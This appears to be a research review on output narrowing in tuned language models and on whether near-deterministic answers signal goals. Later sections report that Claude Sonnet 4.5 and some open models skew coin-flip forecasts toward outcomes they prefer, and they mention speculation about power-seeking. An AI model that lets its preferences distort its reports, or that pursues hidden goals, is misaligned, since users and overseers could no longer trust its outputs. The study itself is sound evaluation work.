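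The researchers also measured OLMo-2 7B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, at successive stages of training. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. DPO increased the distance about as much as supervised tuning did, whereas supervised tuning removed most of the variety in the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied. Each OLMo-2 stage builds on the one before, so we can't tell from these figures what DPO or reinforcement learning would have done alone. The increase does not require RLHF, since it also occurred in Mistral's tuned model, whose public description mentions supervised tuning but no RLHF.

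Jang and colleagues included a control to test whether any further training might have had the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 but was trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, without instruction tuning. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far better than the tuned model's 0.540. This suggests that instruction tuning caused the effect, but doesn't show which part of the tuning was responsible.

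### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model. When they asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, it answered B in all 200. When they asked for 1 and 5 with equal probability, and never 2, 3 or 4, it answered 1 every time. The model therefore used the information about which outcomes were allowed and which was most likely to pick one answer.

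The raw scores show the same thing. With no target stated, A's score was 6.5 higher than B's. Stating the 70/30 target widened the gap to 14.75, although the correct gap is 0.85. A user would need a temperature of about 17 to get a 70/30 split from these scores, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

GPT-4o did far better when the researchers asked it to describe the distribution. Its average distance was 0.03 both when it listed 20 outcomes in one reply and when it wrote out the probabilities. Eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time, including some that warned the model about its bias or told it to reason step by step, gave distances between 0.43 and 0.52.

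The prompt had stated the probabilities, so the model could copy them, which makes this contrast less impressive. A test by Jang and colleagues is more informative. It used 100 survey questions that the Pew Research Center had put to American adults. In one condition, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, with a prompt giving each person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, it estimated the overall distribution of answers in a single reply. The estimates had an average distance of 0.22 from Pew's results, compared with 0.46 for the simulated people. Even on the 25 questions where the estimates were worst, their distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated people.

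In a separate test that repeated each question 50 times, a simulated person gave identical answers all 50 times in 57% of cases. Real people who share six such traits still disagree, so the answers should have varied more. Randomly changing the order of the options and the wording of the question reduced the average distance from 0.46 to 0.36. The added variety was partly realistic, since the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans moved closer to those in Pew's data.

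Tuning made Llama 3.1 8B much worse at single draws but better at producing lists of 20 outcomes. The average distance for the lists was 0.08 for the base model and 0.06 for the tuned one.

Listing is easier partly because the model can see what it has already written and keep the proportions right. But a list can have the right proportions without being random. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that some long lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the same values every ten numbers. Across many lists, the first numbers also failed to follow the target distribution.

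### Why reasoning does not supply the randomness

A standard method for drawing from a 70/30 distribution is to take a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it is below 0.7. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to follow this method in its reasoning. The model applied the rule correctly, but its numbers were not random. On the 70/30 target, they all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time.

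*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) includes some of the reasoning from a Llama 3.1 model that was supposed to return 1 with probability 0.75. In one reply, the model divided the interval from 0 to 1 correctly, then wrote that it had no random number generator and would make "a fair and transparent decision" to choose a number from the larger part. In another, it proposed flipping three fair coins and returning 0 only if all three came up heads, then assumed a result of tails, heads, tails. Even with real coin flips, this plan would have returned 0 with a probability of 12.5% instead of the required 25%.

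Models sample much better when the user supplies a random number. Gu and colleagues put a fresh random number in each prompt and asked Qwen3 models to convert it into a draw from the target distribution. Models with at least 8 billion parameters passed statistical tests for both an even spread over ten digits and a bell curve. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models failed both tests when asked to draw without such a number. The larger models could therefore do the calculation but lacked a source of randomness.

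A language model has access to a source of randomness, because the sampling program draws each token at random. This randomness can help only if the model assigns the right probabilities to tokens before it commits to an answer. Gu and colleagues tested this by turning reasoning off and asking for a random digit from 0 to 9. The Think version of Olmo 3 7B gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while its base model gave each digit between 6% and 14%. The total variation distance from a uniform distribution was 0.11 for the base model and 0.65 for the Think version.

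Being able to run code does not always let a model sample from a distribution. Gemini models given a code tool wrote suitable programs, but the environment seemed to start from the same random seed each time, so the results repeated. Telling the models to seed the generator with the current time helped, although Gemini 2.5 did not always do so.

The failure can defeat the purpose of a request. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to guard four servers by choosing one to inspect in each call, and told them to choose each equally often so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. An attacker would succeed 75% of the time if the choices were even. An attacker who learned the pattern and targeted the least-inspected server would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

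A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the right distribution. The model may represent the distribution well and still respond as if the request had one best answer. Training could encourage this, because a grader who sees a single reply of "A" has no reason to mark it down. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of replies instead, but they did not test this.

### Raters' preference for typical text

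Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame part of the narrowing on the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + a \log \pi_0(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model, and $a$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty of weight $b$ gives

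$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + a/b}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{b}\right)$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Without the bias, training to the optimum would leave these probabilities unchanged, as in the tied case that GX-Chen and colleagues analysed. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, the exponent is 6, and the first joke's probability rises to 0.92 because the bias favours whichever joke was already more common.

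To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability, and the estimated bias was 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but some of the preference may be justified, since a typical answer can also be clearer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that collecting more ratings would not remove a bias that the raters share.

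The paper's own results show that the bias cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems differed in meaning at each stage of training a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised tuning, then to 10.8% after DPO. The larger fall came before the model had trained on any preference ratings. Supervised tuning does not always have this effect, however. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

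### Asking for several answers with probabilities

As a remedy, *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but a model asked for a distribution gives the most typical distribution, which can include varied jokes. The written probabilities represent how often each answer should appear, whereas the stated confidence discussed earlier represents how likely a factual answer is to be right.

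On poems, stories and jokes, this prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as asking for one answer at a time. For the Tülu 3 poems, the score stayed at about 30% throughout post-training. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
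| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for several answers. Asking for probabilities as well mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it helped little or not at all on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it gave 93% of the correct ones if simply asked for all of them, and 87% if also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B did slightly better when asked for probabilities, giving 94% rather than 92%.

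The method also leaves open which distribution a model should describe. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its average probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text. Those frequencies are a sensible target for a forecast of text, but a user who wanted each of the 50 states to have a 2% chance would need to say so. Once the model has written a distribution, someone or something else still has to sample from it. In Jang and colleagues' tests, a separate program did this using the probabilities that GPT-4o wrote.

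### Training a model to sample

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 post-trained models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to generate random numbers themselves. Each prompt asked for one number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and width. The researchers trained the models on 24 kinds of distribution and kept 12 others for testing.

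The researchers compared two kinds of training target. The "soft" target gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the valid answers are 12, 17 and 35, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 or 3 with probability 0.5 each, and after a 1 the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.4 or 7 with probability 0.6. The "hard" target gives the model only one sampled answer at a time, so it would see 17 in about 30% of the examples. Training on these samples uses ordinary log loss, so both methods train the model toward the same distribution. The hard target needed about ten times as many updates in the main experiments, though the two methods did about equally well with the same number.

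Both methods typically reduced the error between the sampled numbers and the targets by a factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution the models had not trained on. Some of the improvement carried over to requests such as naming a random city. Before training, 11% of Qwen3 14B's answers to such requests were distinct, compared with 49% after training with soft targets and 36% with hard ones. The share also rose in seven other models but fell in the smallest Qwen3 model and both Llama models.

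The main harm was a substantial drop in scores on school mathematics problems, perhaps because the training used only short answers without reasoning. Overall ability fell in most of the smaller models, while some larger ones improved. With soft targets, seven models also became worse at writing multiple-choice questions in the required format.

After training with soft targets, 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary text as well as before or better, so they had not simply become more random everywhere. Since that training took only 189 updates to a small set of added weights, a tuned model's narrow output seems fairly easy to reverse on requests of this kind. The study did not include the original base models, so it can't show whether the training restored an ability the models once had or taught a new one.

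### A fair die or a person's guess

A model that answers "42" when asked for a random number may be predicting what a person would say. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) gives figures for the request "flip a fair coin". People answered heads 80% of the time, and models did so at the following rates at T = 1:

| Source of answers | Heads | Distance from a fair coin | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
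| Qwen | 81% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Qwen simulated coin flips poorly but predicted human answers almost perfectly. Llama 3.1's answers were too predictable to match even human ones. Human habit can therefore explain part of the bias in these answers, but not all of it in every model.

The right standard depends on the request. "Pick a number" in a guessing game could reasonably call for a human-like answer, and a researcher simulating people would want one. A teacher who uses a model to decide where to put the right answer in each quiz question needs an even spread, and Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models put it at C far too often. A prompt that states the probabilities, like those of Jang and colleagues, makes clear what the user wants. But the model could still be giving a human-like answer,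 because a person told to answer A with probability 0.7 might also just say "A". Testing this would require asking many people the same question once each and comparing their answers with the models'.

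## Whether near-deterministic output is evidence of a goal

A model that pursues a goal might give nearly the same answer every time, but so might a model with a narrow habit, or one that accurately forecasts a repetitive speaker. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus wrote that the "type signature" of text-davinci-002's behaviour resembled a goal-directed agent's more than a simulator's. In programming, a function's type signature states what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. janus did not set out an argument for the resemblance, but the post suggests one:

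1. A simulator's output is as varied as the prompt leaves open.
2. The model's output was narrow on prompts that leave a lot open.
3. A goal-directed policy concentrates on the best action.
4. The model is therefore more like a goal-directed policy than a simulator.

In the later correction, janus wrote that the model's unfounded confidence and its attractors had been reasons to believe OpenAI trained it with RLHF. The attractors had made janus suspect that training scored where a text ended up, not just its next token.

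### Hard cases

An ideal forecaster is as uncertain about the next words as the prompt warrants, but a prompt can leave less uncertainty than it seems to. If it quotes the first line of a famous speech, the following words are almost certain. A prompt can also identify a speaker with fixed habits, such as a butler in a novel who answers every request with "Very good, sir". An accurate forecaster would give that reply a probability close to 1 after the next request, although other butlers might say many other things.

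Whether text-davinci-002's output was too narrow therefore depends on who is supposed to be speaking. "Are bugs real?" has many plausible answers if anyone on the internet might be replying, but far fewer if tuning has made the speaker a tactful assistant. The fair-die prompts are better evidence of a failed simulation but poor evidence of a goal, since it is hard to see what goal reporting the highest number would serve. On other prompts, the most likely number changed with the format of the request, which looks more like a learned pattern than a goal.

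A goal-directed policy concentrates its probability on one action only if that action is better than all the others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines the best policy for a goal as one that divides its probability equally among all the optimal actions. Some goals require randomness. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock will lose every round to an opponent who notices, so a good player chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability. The Gemini models that guarded four servers in the last section had a similar task, and their predictability made them worse at it.

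janus also noticed that text-davinci-002 gave almost no probability to many continuations that were consistent with the accuracy and harmlessness OpenAI had trained for. If those continuations would have served the goal just as well, the goal doesn't explain why the model avoided them.

Many systems are deterministic without having a goal. A recorded station announcement is the same every time it plays. A base model at temperature 0 always gives the same continuation of a given prompt, but it has the same weights as at temperature 1, and changing the temperature does not give it a goal.

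Narrow output is strong evidence of a goal only if models without goals rarely produce it. For illustration, suppose that 90% of goal-directed policies answer open questions narrowly, compared with 5% of base models, and that a model has a 20% chance of being goal-directed before we see its output. If the only alternative is a base model, narrow answers raise that chance to 82%. If the alternative is a tuned model without goals, and 80% of such models also answer narrowly, the chance rises only to 22%. The second comparison is more realistic for chat models, since supervised tuning alone removed most of the variety from the output of the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied.

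### The same outputs under two descriptions

A simulator and a goal-directed policy take the same kind of input and return the same kind of output. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if an observer describes it by how it turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by the goal it optimises. In their notation, a device and an agent's policy both take the history so far and return a probability distribution over the next output. A language model does the same whether it is forecasting text or choosing outputs to reach a goal.

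The probabilities themselves can't settle the question either, because any set of them fits both descriptions. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that a model gives to reply $y$. The model is a perfect forecaster of one population of documents, namely the ones it writes itself. It is also the optimal policy for the reward

$$r(y) = b \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $b$ the weight of the KL penalty, provided that the starting model gives some probability to every reply the tuned model can write. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the optimum gives back $\pi$ exactly. The reward is artificial, because it pays the model for whatever it already does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that any measure of goal-directedness needs some way to exclude made-to-fit goals like this one, or every policy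 will count as pursuing a goal.

One way to exclude systems without goals is to ask what would change their output probabilities. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. A company that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

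A goal-directed policy's probabilities depend on what its actions would bring about. If a different action would now lead to the goal, the policy would shift toward it. A forecaster's probabilities depend instead on evidence about how the text continues. That evidence can include what an action would bring about, since someone predicting a chess master's next move has to consider which moves would win.

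This definition handles the rock-paper-scissors player correctly. Suppose the rules change so that a win with rock takes two points from the loser instead of one. The best strategy is now to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. If the player switches to it, the entropy of the player's moves falls only from 1.58 bits to 1.50, but the shift toward paper shows that the player responds to the payoffs. A machine that chose each move a third of the time regardless of the payoffs would have looked the same as the player before the change.

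### Varying the evidence and the stakes

An experiment based on the definition could vary the evidence and the stakes one at a time. Suppose a farmer asks a model, "Will there be frost tonight?" If the answer is yes, he will cover his crop, which costs £100. If he leaves it uncovered and there is a frost, he will lose £200 or £1,000, depending on the crop.

The table gives the probability of "yes" for three imaginary systems. The forecaster predicts what a truthful record of the night will show. The crop-protecting policy chooses the answer with the lower expected cost to the farmer. The last system gives a stock answer.

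| Chance of frost | Loss from frost | Forecaster | Crop-protecting policy | Stock answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £200 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | £1,000 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | £200 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | £1,000 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

With a 30% chance of frost, the expected loss is £60 for the cheaper crop and £300 for the more valuable one, so spending £100 on covering is worthwhile only for the more valuable crop. The forecaster responds to the chance of frost but not to the value of the crop. The policy responds to both, and the stock answer responds to neither. The policy and the stock answer differ only in the first row, and both have zero entropy in every row, so an evaluator who measured only how varied the answers were could not tell them apart.

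A stakes test can detect only goals that the chosen stakes affect. A policy that aimed to be right as often as possible would say no at a 30% chance and yes at 80%, whatever the crop was worth. To detect that goal, the evaluator would have to change the reward for a right answer.

With a language model, it is also hard to change the stakes without changing the evidence. A prompt that mentions a £1,000 loss may resemble documents about severe frosts, so even a pure forecaster might become more likely to say yes. Kenton and colleagues' method includes a check that helps, which is to cut the link between an action and its effects and test whether the action still responds to the stakes. The prompt could say that the farmer will not read the answer until the next morning. The crop-protecting policy should then stop responding to the value of the crop, but a forecaster that merely associates large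 losses with frost should still respond to it.

A simulator could pass both tests if it were predicting a character with goals. If the prompt introduces a cautious adviser, an accurate prediction of her answer depends on the crop's value, unless she knows the farmer will read the answer too late. The tests would then detect the adviser's goal. To check whether the model shares it, an evaluator could replace her with a rival who wants the crop to fail. A simulator's answers should follow the rival's aims, while a policy that protects crops whoever is speaking should keep helping the farmer. This is harder to test if training has made the model play the same character in nearly every conversation. An evaluator could also ask for a forecast of something no character controls, as Marks and colleagues did with coin flips.

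### Whether the model adapts or only its training did

Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat attached to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

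They draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning. The training process adapts when actions have different consequences, but the finished policy generally does not, because its weights no longer change. If raters had preferred firm answers about whether bugs are real, OpenAI's tuning would presumably have produced a model that gave them. Training may have selected text-davinci-002's stock reply for its effect on raters, even if the finished model does not choose replies for their effects.

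Psychologists similarly distinguish habits from goal-directed action. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes habits as automatic and relatively insensitive to the value of the goal, and goal-directed behaviour as selecting actions by their outcomes. It mentions a test called instrumental devaluation, in which an experimenter makes a reward worthless and observes whether the animal keeps working for it. If the animal does, the behaviour is probably a habit.

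Users can tell a chat model about a change without altering its weights, so it can adapt in a way that a thermostat cannot. Kenton and colleagues note that natural language makes it easy to inform people of new consequences, and the same applies to a model reading a prompt. For a devaluation test, the prompt could say that the reader will ignore any answer that leaves the matter open. A model that still ended by saying the choice is up to the individual would seem to be following a habit. One that gave a firm answer might be pursuing the reader's attention, or it might be treating the sentence as an instruction about style. The evaluator could separate these two explanations by changing which kind of answer the reader ignores, without saying which kind is wanted.

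Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly only under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and break ties in a fixed order. Chat models don't reliably meet either of these two assumptions. Because their answers are sampled, an evaluator would need many samples in each condition or access to the log-probabilities. The result also depends on what the evaluator records. If a model's goal is the user's approval, but the evaluator records only whether the user clicks a link that leads to approval, the method will label the click as the goal.

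### Reaching the same end by another route

A policy that pursues an outcome should look for another route when its usual one is blocked. janus's edits to the answers tested this only partly, because they left the usual ending available.

Returning to the same state is also a weak sign of a goal on its own. Kenton and colleagues cite Alex Flint's proposed definition of an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. janus's attractors seem to fit this definition, but so does a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, even though the marble would not find a way round a barrier.

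In the wedding-party anecdote, the model interrupted a story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. janus suggested that this could be a simple form of power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving to a position that allows more outcomes, because a section break frees the new text from the constraints of the old. janus predicted that the model would insert more breaks when the story offered no short and plausible way to reach a wedding, and that further optimisation would also increase their number. janus expected other over-optimised models to behave similarly. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI had not investigated the behaviour further.

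Testing the prediction about blocked stories would distinguish a response to obstacles from a habit of inserting breaks at a constant rate. It would not rule out a forecaster trained on stories that all end in weddings, since people writing such stories would also change the scene when the plot got stuck. The evaluator would still need to change how endings are rewarded, for instance by telling the model that this reader gives weddings the lowest score.

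Everitt and colleagues tested persistence in chat models more directly, using a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model has to build a tower from 15 blocks. The tower falls once it reaches a certain height, and the model can then rebuild it or give up. Another task replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and adds distracting Wikipedia extracts to 20% of the status updates. A model that recited a fixed sequence of moves would fail this second task, because the blocks would no longer be where the sequence required.

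Everitt and colleagues also counted how many times a model measured a block when each measurement was slightly inaccurate and each additional one helped less. A high count could indicate persistence, but they warn that a language model can get stuck repeating its own output. The count therefore can't show whether the model kept measuring deliberately or was looping.

### What an observer can infer from behaviour alone

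An evaluator often has only a record of what a system did. Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to estimate from such a record whether the system is an agent. They start with equal probabilities for "agent" and "device" and model each as a weighted mixture of many possible systems. Whichever mixture gave the observed actions a higher probability then becomes more probable.

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices choose each move based on their last move and what is directly in front of them. The possible agents try to reach one of the balloons, with some chance of error at each step. In the table, a lower number means the description predicted the path better.

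| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Taking a slow route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, but only slightly |

The numbers are negative log-probabilities, so a difference of 6.9 means odds of about 1,000 to 1. Running in circles is very predictable, yet the odds favour a device by more than 200 million to 1. On the slow route, the system took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but the goal still explained its path better than any simple rule. The result therefore depends on whether a goal predicts the actions better than a direct rule does, not on how predictable the actions are.

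To apply this to a chat model, an evaluator would need a list of possible goals, a model of how users react to replies, and a set of devices to compare the goals with. The choice of devices could decide the result. If the set contained only simple rules, almost any sensible conversation would look like an agent's work. A fairer comparison would be a base model prompted so that the likely writer is an assistant. Fortier and colleagues got near-identical metaphors from base models this way, so a predictor without preference training can account for at least some stock answers.

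Allowing every computable device creates a different problem, because the odds in favour of "agent" can then never exceed a fixed limit, however long the record gets. One of these devices is a program that takes a goal and works out the best action, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed amount of extra code. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to devices that need a lot of computation, which loosens the limit. The answer then depends partly on how the observer weighs computing time, and they accept that their probability is relative to an observer.

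Kenton and colleagues also object that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is already so simple that describing it by a goal can't make the description shorter. They add that a record of actual behaviour can't show that a system is optimal only by accident, like the rock in the pipe. Both problems apply to a chat model's single "yes" or "no", but experiments that change the consequences can still be informative there.

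### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single decision, the assumed goal $U$ predicts action $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, E[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, E[U \mid d', s])}$$

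where $E[U \mid d, s]$ is how well the action is expected to serve the goal and $\beta$ sets how consistently the system pursues it. The score is the average log-probability that this formula gives to the system's real actions, using the best value of $\beta$, minus the log-probability from random guessing. Allowing $\beta$ to vary means that an incompetent system can still have a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues' main example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. The table compares the entropy of the mouse's moves, given where the cheese is, with its score for the goal of getting cheese. Both use natural logarithms. They calculate the scores for the mice that go toward the cheese, and the other scores follow from their definition.

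| Mouse | Entropy | Score for getting cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0.69 | 0 |

Three of the mice are completely deterministic, but the one that always goes right scores zero, because assuming that it wants cheese would predict its moves no better than chance. The mouse that avoids the cheese gets the maximum score because the measure also counts consistent movement away from an outcome. A good rock-paper-scissors player has a goal but would score zero, like the random mouse, because it chooses each move equally often.

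The mouse that always goes right also scores 0.69 if the supposed goal concerns its own movement instead of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the set of possible goals is flexible enough, every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They conclude that scoring a language model on its own output would not be very insightful.

Inferring a goal from low entropy makes this mistake in numerical form. Take a fixed prompt with $n$ possible tokens, and allow the goal to be any function of the token. Choosing $\beta U(x) = \log \pi(x)$ predicts the model's probabilities perfectly, so the score is

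$$\log n - H(\pi)$$

which is simply the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy. In the Australian example from the beginning of this report, the score is 0.38 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.94 bits at 0.5, and it approaches 1.58 bits as the temperature falls to zero. By this measure, a user could make a base model more goal-directed by turning down the temperature.

A useful score for a chat model would need a target outside the model's own text, such as whether the user's program runs. It would also have to account for the request, because a model that follows instructions pursues different ends for different users. MacDermott and colleagues add that the evaluator must be able to run other policies in the same environment, not just examine a record of past behaviour. For a chat model, that would mean giving the same users other kinds of reply.

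The strength of the evidence for a goal also depends on how easily the goal can be met. In an experiment on a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four. The optimal policy's goal-directedness score for reaching the target fell because more policies would have succeeded. But the policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so its score for the narrower goal of reaching those squares stayed high. A model's near-identical answers may be a similar case. If raters would have liked many different replies equally well, always giving one of them is strong evidence of a tendency toward that reply but weak evidence of an aim to please raters.

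Everitt and colleagues take a different approach and ask how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result with the model's abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

Testing each of the model's abilities separately gives an estimate of the best result it could achieve. Suppose random choices produced towers averaging 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 19 cm, and it built towers of 17 cm. The score would be 0.5. To use the score elsewhere, an evaluator needs a task that has a clear measure of success and divides into parts the model can attempt separately.

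Most of the eight chat models tested in March and April 2025 did not fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, ahead of GPT-4o, which always gave the same answer when Jang and colleagues asked for a 70/30 split. The tasks are too different to show how repetitive output relates to goal-directedness, but a model can evidently give the same answer every time in one setting without being fully goal-directed in another. These models are now old, and the tests measure only how well a model pursues a goal given in the prompt, not whether it has goals of its own.

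A behavioural score can also depend on the situations a policy encounters. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that understanding a network's internal workings could eventually show which outcomes it pursues in a way that holds up across situations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches by varying a language-model agent's environment in controlled ways and probing its internal representations.

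## Whether an assistant's preferences change its forecasts

A forecaster should give heads and tails equal probability in a fair coin toss, whatever depends on the result, but a policy that favours one result might not. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for such a forecast, its probabilities moved toward the result the Assistant would prefer.

### The coin in the user's message

The prompt is an unfinished message from a user who is tossing a coin to choose between two tasks for the model. The task for heads is to calculate the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and the task for tails is to write a program that calculates how to poison a city's water supply to cause the most harm. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the dice problem was among Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program was among its least preferred. The message breaks off at "it came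 up", and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

This example alone proves little, because models tend to output heads anyway, as the earlier coin-flip figures showed. *japancolorado's shortform* found the same bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To control for this bias, Marks and colleagues built 50 variants by pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and assigning each pair to heads and tails both ways. For each variant, they divided the probability of the preferred outcome by the combined probability of heads and tails. A model that assigned heads 90% regardless of the tasks would score 0.90 on half the variants and 0.10 on the other half, for an average of 0.50. Sonnet 4.5's average was substantially higher, so a bias toward heads can't explain the result.

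A strong habit can still hide part of a preference. Suppose a preference multiplies the odds of the favoured side by 4. With no habit, that side gets a probability of 0.80. If habit alone would give heads 9-to-1 odds, the favoured side gets 0.97 when it is heads and 0.31 when it is tails, an average of 0.64.

The base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically stayed near 50%. It also learned from the way people ordinarily write about coin tosses, so that writing is unlikely to explain the lean. Post-training must have created the lean or brought it out, but the comparison doesn't show how. Post-training may have given the model a preference about the outcome, or it may have changed the model's expectations by teaching it that conversations with an assistant rarely turn to mass poisoning.

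All five dispreferred tasks were seriously harmful, so the lean could come from a preference among tasks or from a mechanism that makes harmful requests less likely in any text.

### The same test on open models

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The study paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones, for 100 pairs. Each pair appeared in four versions, which varied the side of the coin and the order of the tasks, so a bias toward the task described first would also cancel out.

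Most base models stayed close to 50%, and most tuned models leaned toward the harmless task. The table converts the average lean of six tuned models into a probability of the harmless outcome. For the last column, Nguyen separately asked each model which task it would rather do and compared the strength of that preference with the lean on the same pair.

| Tuned model | Probability of the harmless outcome | Correlation with stated preference |
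|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79% | 0.47 |

Larger models generally leaned further, though the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model leaned slightly further than the 32-billion one. Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly toward harm, which Nguyen could not explain. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B noticeably favored the answer "heads" in the chat format, so their averages may understate the preference.

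The correlations suggest that the lean in the forecasts follows the Assistant's preferences. They could also have a simpler cause, since a more blatantly harmful task might both strengthen the stated preference and make the request seem less likely.

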